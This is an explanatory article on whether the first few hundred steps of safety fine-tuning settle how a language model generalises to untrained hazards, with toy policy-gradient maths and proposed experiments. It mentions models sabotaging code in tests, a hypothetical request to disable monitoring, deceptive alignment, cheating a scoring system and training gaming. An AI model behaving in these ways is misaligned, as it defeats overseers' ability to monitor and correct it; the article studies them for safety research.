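# Whether the first steps of safety fine-tuning fix how a language model behaves on untrained hazards

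## Safety fine-tuning and the hazards it does not cover

Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a pretrained language model to behave safely, such as by declining to explain how to build a bomb while still helping with a chemistry assignment. No developer can list every dangerous request a model will receive, so the training data leaves out most hazards. How the model behaves on these untrained hazards depends on how it generalises from its training examples. Researchers disagree about when that behaviour is decided. The first few hundred updates of safety fine-tuning may decide it, with later training only filling in details. Pretraining may have decided it already, or it may always remain open to change through further training.

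### How training proceeds

In pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it, often over trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but does not reliably answer as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to do so, using prompts paired with the answers it should give. Preference optimisation usually comes next, using pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better than the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring system rewards them, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely.

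Safety data can enter at any of these stages, and in SFT even a small share can have a large effect. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) mixed 1,000 refusals of toxic prompts into 20,000 ordinary examples. The models with 7 and 8 billion parameters then refused more than 90% of toxic prompts, and the one with 1.5 billion refused about 75%.

All of these methods work by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from what the training data asks for. For SFT, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, write it out, the loss on one example is

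$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the target answer, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to that token. A token to which the model gives probability 0.01 adds 4.6 to the loss. One to which it gives 0.99 adds only 0.01, so there is almost nothing left to learn from it.

Training software computes the loss on a batch, a small group of examples, and adjusts every trainable weight in the direction that lowers the loss. One update is a step. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment, and one full pass through the data is an epoch. Many experiments on this subject save memory with a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096,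 a rank-16 adapter trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

### Measuring refusal

The simplest measure of safety training is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests a model declines. Another is the attack success rate, the share for which it gives the harmful answer. For both, a person or program has to judge each answer, which is harder than it sounds.

A simple way to detect refusals is to search for stock phrases. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, count an answer as a refusal if one of ten phrases, such as "I cannot", appears in its first 300 characters. This method matched a trained classifier on 97 to 99% of answers. But an answer that doesn't refuse isn't necessarily harmful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, describe a model that answered a request for fake news with an absurd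 story about pirates. Two automatic evaluators flagged the story for violence, while two others treated it as parody.

When Wan and colleagues ran eight evaluators over the same answers from two models, the evaluators disagreed, with attack success rates ranging from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator's counts gave 4.2% and 5.0%, but there was only one annotator, so these figures are only a reference point. One evaluator rated the first model clearly more vulnerable than the second, and another rated it clearly less vulnerable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates often cannot support the comparisons people draw from them. The safest evidence about timing is a curve from a single experiment that uses the same prompts and the same evaluator at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at a given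 step). Comparing rates reported by different teams is much riskier.

### One set of refusals, several ways to generalise

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on several thousand requests about weapons and illegal drugs, each paired with a refusal, along with ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. After training, the model refuses every new weapons or drug request in the test set. A company then puts the model to work on its servers, where a user asks it to sabotage the monitoring system so that certain activity leaves no record.

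The training data does not determine how the model responds. The model may have learned to decline whatever would help someone do serious damage, in which case it refuses. It may instead have learned to decline requests about weapons and drugs, in which case it complies, because this request looks like routine system administration. Or it may react to alarming words, so that it refuses when the user writes "sabotage", complies when the user writes "pause the alerts", and refuses to help a programmer kill a frozen process. It could also have learned to refuse only in conversation, and comply once it has tools to act with. All four behaviours fit the training examples equally well, so a perfect refusal rate on weapons and drugs does not show which one the model learned. "Direction of generalisation" refers to which of these behaviours appears.

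*Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports that the refusal rate on harmless prompts that resembled toxic ones rose along with the rate on toxic prompts, and passed 20%. The paper's explanation is that training on one prompt $x$ shifts the answer to another prompt $x'$ roughly in proportion to a similarity $K(x', x)$, which depends on how far the two prompts pull the model's weights in the same direction. This similarity was high between toxic prompts and their harmless lookalikes. If the explanation is right, a model trained to refuse weapons requests will also refuse sabotage requests to the extent that it already processes the two alike, whether or not they seem alike to a human reader. However, the analysis covers only the first token of the answer, and the similarity was measured on just 25 prompts of each kind.

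Models that behave safely in chat may also behave unsafely when they use tools. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), three commercial models went ahead with a tool call on 21 to 44% of harmful requests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that safety data made up almost entirely of chat had been enough for chat but not for tool use. Adding training cases that resembled the failed test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. This is the practical reason for treating untrained hazards as a separate question. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models sabotaged code in test scenarios.

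The same training can also generalise differently in different models. *The Missing Half* (2026) examines another kind of risky behaviour, which arises while a model is still in training. Fine-tuning on refusals sharply reduced this behaviour in two Qwen3 models but barely reduced it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on documents they trained on beforehand.

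### What "a few hundred steps" means

Steps are a poor unit for the claim that the first few hundred steps fix how a model behaves on untrained hazards, because the number of examples in a step varies between studies. In *Safety Offset Learning*, a study of how harmless training data can weaken refusals, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned for 300 steps at a batch size of 4. That is 1,200 examples, or a little over one pass through a set of 1,000. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples such as insecure code. They made one pass through 5,400 examples at a batch size of 128, which took 43 steps (5,400 ÷ 128 ≈ 42.2, rounded up because the last batch was partly full). Their run had about a seventh as many steps as the run by Wang and colleagues but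 covered four and a half times as many examples.

Some safety fine-tuning runs are shorter than a few hundred steps. The run in *Before Retrieval Begins* used 160 examples, three epochs and an effective batch size of 8, which makes 60 steps. Saying that the first few hundred steps settled that model's behaviour would be trivially true, because they cover the whole run.

Counting examples instead of steps makes training runs easier to compare, but it isn't enough. The count doesn't distinguish a thousand different examples from a hundred seen ten times, and it ignores the learning rate, which affects how far each step moves the weights. *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018) showed that, for neural networks in general, the number of steps needed to reach a given result depends on the batch size, the learning rate and other settings, so a fair comparison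 has to retune the other settings for each batch size. The number of examples per step can vary even within a single study. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) used batch sizes from 2 to 128, depending on the size of the model and of the dataset, so 300 steps would be 600 examples at the smallest batch size and 38,400 at the largest.

A third option is to measure progress as a fraction of the run. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) defines "drift time" as the share of a training stage's steps that a model needs to come close to the highest or lowest level its stance on a topic ever reaches. This measure is easier to compare across experiments, but it depends on where the researchers chose to stop. If nothing further happens, doubling the length of the run halves the drift time. The measure also cannot resolve anything finer than the gap between checkpoints.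 Bhatia and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 or 500 steps, depending on the dataset, while Schreiber and Goldstein saved one every 5. A change that was complete by step 40 would look like a single jump in Bhatia and colleagues' checkpoints, but Schreiber and Goldstein's would show it clearly. A claim about early steps is therefore usable only alongside the batch size, the learning rate, the number of distinct examples and the length of the whole run.

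### First tokens and first steps

Qi and colleagues showed that safety training mainly alters the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Such an opening prevents most harmful answers even in the base version of the model, which has had no safety training. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 5.4% when the researchers wrote "I cannot fulfill" at the start of its answer and let it continue.

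They also compared the two versions token by token along a set of harmful answers. The models' predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones, which suggests that the safety-trained model has little protection once an answer is under way. Consistent with this, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when it was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

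In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trace this to the training loss. Once a refusal has begun with "I cannot", a base model can already predict much of the rest, so training has little to correct there and nearly all of the learning happens on the opening tokens. Their proof assumes that the base model is almost certain of every later token. In their measurements, the probability of the next token rose steeply after the opening but levelled off at around one half, so the proof idealises a real tendency.

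All of this concerns position within an answer, whereas the dispute about early training concerns position within a training run, and neither implies the other. A run could spend thousands of steps adjusting only the opening tokens of answers while the range of requests that trigger "I cannot" kept changing until the end. Another run could change answers along their whole length but fix by step 50 which requests the model treats as dangerous.

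Qi and colleagues further trained the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary requests and 256 safety examples, many of which begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. The rate of harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, so the early steps of the original training had not made its shallowness permanent. The experiment does not show whether the range of hazards that the model refuses is equally easy to change.

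### Why the order of the data depends on the answer

Suppose the developer with the weapons and drug examples wants to add 500 examples about sabotage and evading oversight, and must decide where in the fine-tuning run to put them.

If the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning determine how the model generalises, sabotage examples belong at the start, together with the widest range of other hazards the developer can assemble. Starting with only weapons and drugs might teach the model a narrow rule about those topics, and adding sabotage examples several thousand steps later would then correct its behaviour on sabotage but little else. It would also help to test untrained hazards at a very early checkpoint, when restarting would waste little compute. If pretraining has already determined how the model generalises, reordering the fine-tuning data would achieve little, and the developer should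 concentrate on the pretraining documents instead. If generalisation can still change throughout fine-tuning, the data that comes last matters most. The developer would then save the broad safety examples for the end, or keep repeating them, and the main concern would be customers' own fine-tuning of the model.

Developers commonly shuffle the examples within a training stage, so early batches look much like late ones and the question of order hardly arises. But they still have to choose which stage comes first. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that models lost much of their general ability when they learned to refuse harmful requests before learning to decline questions beyond their knowledge, but kept it when trained in the opposite order.

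## Three views of when generalisation is settled

Some researchers think the first few hundred updates of fine-tuning settle how a model generalises (the early-decision view). Others think pretraining settles it (the prior view), and still others think training never settles it permanently (the open-outcome view).

Part of the disagreement is about path dependence, which is how much a finished model depends on the details and order of its training as well as on the data. The early-decision view is right only if path dependence is strong and comes mostly from the start of the run.

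### The first updates decide

Training changes a model only where there is still loss to reduce. Suppose the model most easily learns a link between the vocabulary of weapons and drugs and the opening words of a refusal. After a hundred steps, this link alone gives the right opening a probability of 0.99, so the loss there is close to zero. A feature that responds to intended harm of any kind would have produced the same refusals, but it forms more slowly, and training mostly stops developing it once the link has brought the loss down.

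If fine-tuning works this way, predicting the outcome requires knowing which features the model learns first, not which of the possible end results is simplest. The argument also depends on later training building on those early features rather than replacing them.

Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, applies similar reasoning to a more distant risk, that a model might behave well in training only to protect its own goals. Wheaton considers this very unlikely if the model understands its developers' intended goal before it becomes strongly goal-directed. It would be more dangerous if the model became strongly goal-directed first.

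In *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, Robert Kirk argues more directly that the random seed or the order of the data can determine which combination of features a fine-tuning run arrives at. A pretrained model already has many features that would help with the task, and many combinations of them fit the training examples about equally well but behave very differently elsewhere. Kirk's evidence comes from small language models. Separate fine-tuning runs of BERT often ended in different basins (regions of weight space within which models can be averaged without a rise in loss), while runs of RoBERTa, which had much longer pretraining, did not. Large models typically saw their pretraining text only once, so Kirk expects them to behave more like BERT.

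That last step is an analogy, and Kirk, who wrote the post in about two hours, presents it as speculation that experiments could test. Even if it holds, it only partly supports the early-decision view, because runs that differ in seed and data order could diverge at step 50 or at step 5,000.

Geodesic Research, an AI safety organisation in Cambridge, UK, has proposed a mechanism that gives early differences a special role in reinforcement learning. When two behaviours earn similar rewards, the one the model tries more often early on receives more reinforcement, so the model tries it even more often. Geodesic's researchers call this "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

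### How a small lead grows

A small example shows the mechanism at work. Say the model has three strategies for weapons and drug requests:

- A refuses whatever would help someone do serious damage.
- B refuses requests about weapons and drugs, and nothing else.
- C complies.

On these requests A and B both earn a reward of 1, and C earns 0. Each strategy has a raw score, its logit $z_i$, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

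$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \bar r = \sum_i p_i r_i$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward. Exact policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to its effect on $\bar r$, averaged over everything the model might do and not just over a sample. Raising $z_i$ raises $p_i$ and lowers the other probabilities, and working out the derivative gives

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

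The term in brackets measures how much better the strategy is than the current average, and it's the same for A and B. The factor $p_i$, which is how often the model uses the strategy, differs between them. If A starts at 0.10, B at 0.05 and C at 0.85, then A's logit initially rises twice as fast as B's. This increases the ratio of A's probability to B's, which in turn increases A's advantage in speed.

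| Average reward | A | B | A's lead over B | Time elapsed (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 2 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.380 | 0.120 | 3.2 to 1 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 0.791 | 0.109 | 7.2 to 1 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 0.946 | 0.044 | 21.5 to 1 | 64 |
| 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.015 | 66 to 1 | about 530 |

B gains probability at first, because both refusing strategies take probability from C. Later B loses probability to A, even though B earns full reward every time the model uses it.

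Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved that a lead of this kind always widens, provided that some strategy earns less than the best ones. Their proof tracks $v_i = e^{-z_i}$ in place of the logits. For two strategies with equal rewards, $v_A$ and $v_B$ change at the same rate, so the difference between them stays fixed. The ratio of the probabilities is then

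$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = \frac{v_B}{v_A} = 1 + \frac{v_B - v_A}{v_A}$$

and it rises because $v_A$ keeps shrinking. In the example $v_A$ starts at 10 and $v_B$ at 20. By the time the average reward reaches 0.99, $v_A$ has fallen to about 0.487, and $1 + 10/0.487 \approx 21.5$.

A's lead over B grows more slowly late in training because its growth depends on the model still complying sometimes. The logarithm of the lead grows at a rate of $p_C(p_A - p_B)$, which is 0.043 at the start, 0.130 when the average reward is 0.5, and 0.009 when it reaches 0.99. Once the model almost never complies, neither refusing strategy is much better than average, so training reinforces neither much. Raising the average reward from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore takes about seven times as long as all the training before it. In this model, most of the selection between A and B happens while the refusal rate is still rising.

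The same table applies to supervised fine-tuning if the target answer is always the refusal. The average reward is then the probability of the target answer, and the supervised loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. Lowering the loss moves the three probabilities along the same path, but faster at the start.

The result assumes that the rewards of A and B stay exactly equal. It also assumes that the strategies share nothing, so that practising A does not improve B. In a real network, a broad and a narrow refusal rule probably share much of the same computation, and an update that strengthened both equally would leave the lead at 2 to 1. The result also depends on the type of update. Under natural gradient, a method that rescales each update by its effect on the probabilities, the equation becomes $dz_i/dt = r_i$. The lead then stays at 2 to 1, and A and B end with probabilities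 of two thirds and one third.

Real training also estimates the gradient from a sample of answers, which makes the first steps matter in their own right. With eight sampled answers and the starting probabilities above, B appears more often than A about 18% of the time, and the first update then favours B. Whether that reverses A's lead depends on the learning rate. When Geodesic simulated sampled training with the two best strategies equally likely at the start, different runs ended up favouring different strategies. The runs varied less with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Geodesic cautions in the same post that toy models "definitely aren't proof" that language models will behave this way.

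If the early-decision view is right, a developer could start several runs with different seeds and choose between them without finishing them all. When tested on sabotage requests after a few hundred steps, the models should respond differently, and the differences should persist if training continues. The developer could then keep the best run and drop the rest. Geodesic lists a version of this, "rejection sampling" the early steps of reinforcement learning, among the ideas it would like others to test.

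### The model's prior decides

In the worked example, A ends ahead of B only because it started ahead. With exact updates, anyone who knew the starting probabilities could have predicted this before the first step. If the starting probabilities are swapped, training still brings the refusal rate on weapons and drugs to 99%, but the model refuses about 4% of sabotage requests instead of about 95%. The two runs look identical on the training data throughout. Geodesic's simulations show the same pattern with "aligned" and "misaligned" motives that lead to the same actions in training.

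On the prior view, pretraining leaves a model with many ways of answering, some of which it adopts much more readily than others. A few thousand safety examples raise the probability of an existing way of answering rather than creating a new one. If several fit the examples, the model adopts the most accessible. Barzdukas and colleagues connect their mathematics to an older idea, that a pretrained model is a mixture of "personas" and later training narrows the mixture. On this view, an early checkpoint predicts the final model because both reflect tendencies already set in pretraining.

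The geometry of pretrained models gives this some support. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that the region around a pretrained model's weights is dense with versions that do particular tasks better, which makes random guessing and checking a workable training method. If good solutions lie that close, fine-tuning may reach one with only a small change to the weights. But the nearby solutions are diverse, so pretraining can put several behaviours within reach without determining which one fine-tuning reaches. The prior view holds only if one is clearly easier to reach than the others.

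More direct support comes from experiments that change a model's pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems. Discussion of misaligned AI could make the final model less aligned, and adding synthetic examples of AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations made it more aligned. Li and colleagues obtained different values from identical fine-tuning, which supports the same view.

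This view may also fit a finding from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that deleting examples of an unwanted behaviour from the SFT data often does surprisingly little to remove it from the model. The team considers seven hypotheses. One is that the pretrained model could already reach the behaviour easily, so the remaining examples might be enough to bring it out. Another is that those examples carry traces of the behaviour that the filter misses.

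By Kirk's argument, the prior view should hold when pretraining is heavier, because a single set of features is then more likely to stand out as the most useful for the new task, so that every fine-tuning run relies on it. Kirk expected fine-tuning to be more consistent for Chinchilla and LLaMA, smaller models with more training data for their size, than for GPT-3 and PaLM. However, every run may then go wrong in the same way, and the developer has less power to change the result.

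A supporter of the prior view would therefore expect the developer's short runs to behave alike. If they all help with sabotage at step 200, the result reflects the base model, and restarting with a new seed would waste compute. The developer would do better to give several base models the same brief fine-tuning and compare them on untrained hazards.

However, agreement between runs would not fully prove the prior view. Changing the random seed and shuffling the data cover only a small part of what a developer could do on purpose. A thousand ordinary runs might all produce the same behaviour on untrained hazards, even if a few hundred carefully chosen examples at the start would produce different behaviour.

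### The outcome stays open

Supporters of the open-outcome view see no reason to treat the first few hundred steps as special. Each update depends only on the current weights, the current batch and some running averages that the optimiser keeps. Early examples can therefore influence the final model only through the weights, which later examples keep changing. Neural networks also sometimes replace an early solution entirely. In grokking, a network that has memorised its training data switches to a general rule long after the training loss has flattened.

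They can also use the worked example, where A's lead over B lasts only as long as both receive the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that under exact updates with fixed rewards, the probability of any strategy that receives less reward than the best one eventually falls to zero, however high it was at the start. So if the developer adds sabotage requests, on which B fails, B's probability must eventually fall to zero.

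Geodesic works through a case in which the undesirable strategy earns more reward. A model can complete tasks faithfully, which succeeds 80% of the time, or cheat the scoring system, which always succeeds. A model that starts out mostly faithful becomes more faithful at first. By the equation above, the faithful strategy's lead over cheating grows only while it exceeds $(1 - \bar r)/(0.8 - \bar r)$. The required lead is about 1.3 to 1 at an average reward of 0.1, 2 to 1 at 0.6, and 5 to 1 at 0.75. At 0.8, no lead is enough. The model's preference for the faithful strategy can therefore look settled after the first rise in performance and still reverse later, with no change in the data.

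Barzdukas and colleagues produced this kind of switching in real language models. They fine-tuned a model on a mixture of three invented policies. Each policy was to answer questions labelled with years up to a cutoff (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refuse later ones. The model at first followed the 2024 policy 78% of the time. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025 moved it to the 2025 policy (81%), and a further round on questions labelled 2026 moved it to the 2026 policy (96%). This training switched the model between the three policies but did not add a new behaviour. The model never answered a question labelled 2027 correctly, because all three policies were to refuse such questions.

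These were artificial policies with explicit labels, so the experiment shows that a switch is possible but is weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary safety training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* provides evidence from something closer to a production pipeline. In tests unlike the training data, additional reinforcement learning outweighed the effect of earlier documents about aligned or misaligned AI. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. This approach suits the open-outcome view because it looks for a trait's cause in pressures that act throughout training, but it is also compatible with the starting point having a strong influence.

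The open-outcome view has two versions. If the most recent data determines how the model generalises, the developer should put the 500 sabotage examples at the end of the run. If the total data determines it, the examples have the same effect wherever they appear, and the developer should focus on their number and variety. A commenter on *Alignment Pretraining* asked whether its results were due to "data order or content". The commenter proposed giving an ordinary pretrained model the same number of synthetic alignment documents after pretraining but before the usual post-training. If that worked equally well, the results would be due to the documents' content rather than their inclusion in pretraining.

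Under either version, an early test on sabotage requests goes out of date quickly, so the developer would have to repeat it after every stage of training.

### Holding parts of two views

The early-decision and open-outcome views conflict less if one asks how long a correction takes as well as whether it is possible. Suppose B, the narrow rule, is ahead, and the developer makes half of each batch sabotage requests, so that A earns an average reward of 1 and B earns 0.5. With C left out for simplicity, the same equation gives the time A needs to catch up as about 3 units if B leads by 2 to 1, about 28 if B leads by 21.5 to 1, and about 75 if B leads by 66 to 1. The outcome remains open throughout, as the open-outcome view holds, but a late correction takes roughly ten to twenty-five times as long as an early one. With sampled answers it could take even longer, because training can reward A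 only when the model produces an answer that follows A, which by then is rare.

Geodesic's position combines all three views. Its researchers think that long reinforcement learning on practical tasks may be the most serious source of misalignment, which implies that later training can change a model a great deal. They also suspect that misaligned habits, once learned, are hard to remove. They conclude that developers should prepare the model before this training, so that it never tries those habits. Young, the Geodesic researcher behind the toy model, says the group is comparing methods of preparation by how well they prevent early forms of "training gaming", in which a model behaves well because that is what training rewards.

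What counts as "before" also depends on which training stage is treated as the start. Geodesic studies the reinforcement learning that follows a first round of SFT, so it includes pretraining, midtraining and that round in the model's starting point. Someone studying safety fine-tuning as a whole would count the same round among the early steps. The finding that a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes what it becomes could therefore support the prior view under the first definition and the early-decision view under the second.

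Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only SFT after pretraining and skipped the later stages. The two sets of models scored similarly on alignment dilemmas, unsafe answers, excessive refusals and cheating on a coding task. The researchers had not expected this, and they do not claim that the result extends to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. For these two models, it counts against the view that the latest stage of training settles how a model generalises. But the comparison does not separate pretraining from SFT, or early SFT from late SFT, so generalisation could have been settled at any point from the start of pretraining to the end of SFT.

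## Where the views part and how to test them

The claim that generalisation is "fixed early" can mean three things. The weakest version, early change, is that most of the shift in behaviour on untrained hazards happens near the start of the run. A stronger version, early prediction, is that among many runs, the models that refuse the most sabotage requests at step 200 also refuse the most at the end. The strongest, early causation, is that the data in the first steps causes the final behaviour and later data cannot undo it.

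All three views are compatible with early change, and the prior view also implies early prediction. Only the early-decision view requires early causation. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that early interventions can be powerful when path dependence is strong. A developer who wants to rely on such interventions needs evidence of early causation, since early change and early prediction could both hold even if the early data made no lasting difference.

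### Early change without early causation

Emergent misalignment shows that a behaviour can appear within a short stretch of training and still be easy to remove. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appeared early when they trained models on reckless medical advice. With insecure code, it appeared late enough that stopping early could avoid it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that light fine-tuning easily mitigates emergent misalignment, but does not extend the claim to other types of misalignment.

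Huang, Chen and Dong tested this more directly in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026). They trained base models on safe answers to harmful prompts for different numbers of steps, then on unsafe answers. The rate of safe answers quickly fell back to its starting level, however long the safe training had lasted.

The researchers took checkpoints from the unsafe stage whose safety rates were within half a percentage point of the original model's and trained them on safe answers again. Models that had received more safe training earlier still relearned faster. Two models with the same score can therefore respond differently to further training, so early training could cause later behavior even without any visible early change. However, the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so the experiment does not cover untrained hazards.

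### A test for each claim

A checkpoint curve is enough to test for early change. It plots the score on untrained hazards at many points in one training run. Drift time, the measure from *Value Drifts*, summarises such a curve.

To test early prediction, a researcher needs many runs that share a base model and a dataset but differ in their random seed, and then correlates the scores at step 200 with the final scores. Ten runs are barely enough. A correlation of 0.8 across ten runs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.95. Noisy scores also make the correlation look weaker than it is. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, use a standard correction when they compare models:

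$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}}$$

Here $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of the two scores, meaning how closely each would agree with a repeat measurement on fresh answers. If the early score has a reliability of 0.6 and the final score 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.55 gives a corrected correlation of 0.79.

Researchers who fit a model to predict final behaviour should also test it on whole training runs left out of the fitting, because checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) does this by holding out one complete training seed at a time, although it had only three seeds.

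Even a strong correlation would not establish the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used a measurement of the model before fine-tuning to predict how much its answers to different groups of prompts would change, with a correlation near 0.8. But a measurement based on one dataset predicted the changes from fine-tuning on another nearly as well. The measurement mostly identified prompts where the model's answers change easily, whatever the training data.

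To test whether the first steps of fine-tuning cause later behavior, a researcher has to change the early data. In a branching experiment, the researcher trains several copies of one checkpoint on different data. In an order-swap experiment, every run uses the same data in a different order. The idea predates language-model safety. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017) temporarily degraded the input to neural networks, varied when the deficit began and how long it lasted, and found that some early deficits did lasting damage.

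Differences in the amount of each kind of data can confound such a test. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) trained some models on English throughout and others on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half, followed by the same English data. The models that started on other data ended with a higher loss on English. They had also seen about half as much English, so the result alone does not show that it mattered which data came first.

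Testing the prior view also requires comparing several base models, with several fine-tuning seeds for each. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, fine-tuned seven small pretrained models with fourteen seeds each on an artificial geometry task. For most of them, the choice of pretrained model mattered far more than the fine-tuning seed. However, comparing seeds does not test the effect of deliberately chosen early data.

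### A hypothetical branching experiment

The following numbers are invented. Suppose dataset A covers a wide range of hazards and dataset B covers only weapons and drugs. Neither contains sabotage requests or the other hazards in the test. Each run lasts 2,000 steps, and the researcher can switch datasets at step 200. Run AB uses A for the first 200 steps and B for the remaining 1,800, and the other names work the same way. The score is the percentage of safe answers on the untrained hazards:

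- AA scores 80.
- AB scores 76.
- BA scores 52.
- BB scores 50.

The early effect is the average gain from using A instead of B in the first 200 steps, with the later data held fixed. The late effect is the same comparison for the last 1,800 steps:

$$\text{early} = \frac{(AA - BA) + (AB - BB)}{2} = \frac{28 + 26}{2} = 27$$

$$\text{late} = \frac{(AA - AB) + (BA - BB)}{2} = \frac{4 + 2}{2} = 3$$

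If only the quantity of data mattered, the first tenth of training should account for about 3 of the 30 points between AA and BB. It accounts for 27, which strongly supports the view that early training causes the difference. Run BA is the strongest evidence, because 1,800 steps on the better dataset raised its score only 2 points above BB's. The researcher could train BA for another 2,000 steps on A to check whether later data cannot undo the early effect or just takes longer to do so.

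Other results would point elsewhere. All the scores in this table are hypothetical too:

| Pattern | AA | AB | BA | BB | Early effect | Late effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early data dominates | 80 | 76 | 52 | 50 | 27 | 3 |
| Reverse pattern | 80 | 52 | 76 | 50 | 3 | 27 |
| Some of A is enough | 80 | 76 | 78 | 50 | 14 | 16 |
| Neither dataset matters much | 66 | 65 | 64 | 63 | 2 | 1 |

The reverse pattern would count against early causation and for the open-outcome view. But it would not show that recent data has more effect per step, because the last 1,800 steps are nine tenths of the training and should account for 27 points on quantity alone. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could train one model on 200 steps of A followed by 1,800 of B, and another on the same two blocks in the opposite order. If only quantity matters, both should score about 53. If recent data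 matters most, the model that finishes on A should score well above 53 and the other close to 50.

When some of A is enough, the early and late effects look almost equal and the averages hide that A works at either position, so the four scores are worth reporting separately. In the last row, the choice of data hardly matters, as the prior view predicts. This result could also mean that A and B are too alike, so the researcher would need to repeat the experiment on other base models to see whether the scores shift.

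### What can distort the results

Many training runs gradually lower the learning rate, which makes early steps larger than later ones. If the rate falls in a straight line from its peak to zero over 2,000 steps, the first 200 steps contribute 19% of the summed learning rate ($1 - 0.9^2$) and the last 200 only 1% ($0.1^2$). These shares are a rough guide to how much influence the data at each position can have. In the branching example, the schedule would raise the share expected from the first 200 steps from 3 points to 5.7, still far short of 27. It would distort the order-swap experiment more, since dataset A would have about nineteen times as much weight at the start as at the end. A warm-up period, when the learning rate climbs from near zero, has the opposite effect. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by using the same constant learning rate in every stage of an experiment.

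Pass-or-fail scoring can make a gradual change look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that such a test measures only how often an underlying score crosses a threshold. For example, *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) counts a coherent answer as misaligned if a judge model scores its alignment below 30 out of 100. If the average alignment score fell steadily from 50 to 10 over 200 steps, and individual answers were normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 5, the share of misaligned answers would be 2% at step 50, 50% at step 100 and 98% at step 150. Plotting the average score as well would show the steady decline.

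But thresholds don't explain every jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, notes that sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures within single runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models trained with different seeds still fell into separate clusters on a continuous measure.

With too few seeds, ordinary variation between runs can look like an effect of the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same training with different seeds and found that the results varied about twice as much as expected from the benchmark's sampling error. Chang and colleagues compared pairs of pretraining datasets using one safety-trained model per dataset. In 23% of comparisons, the two datasets ranked in the opposite order from when they used six models per dataset.

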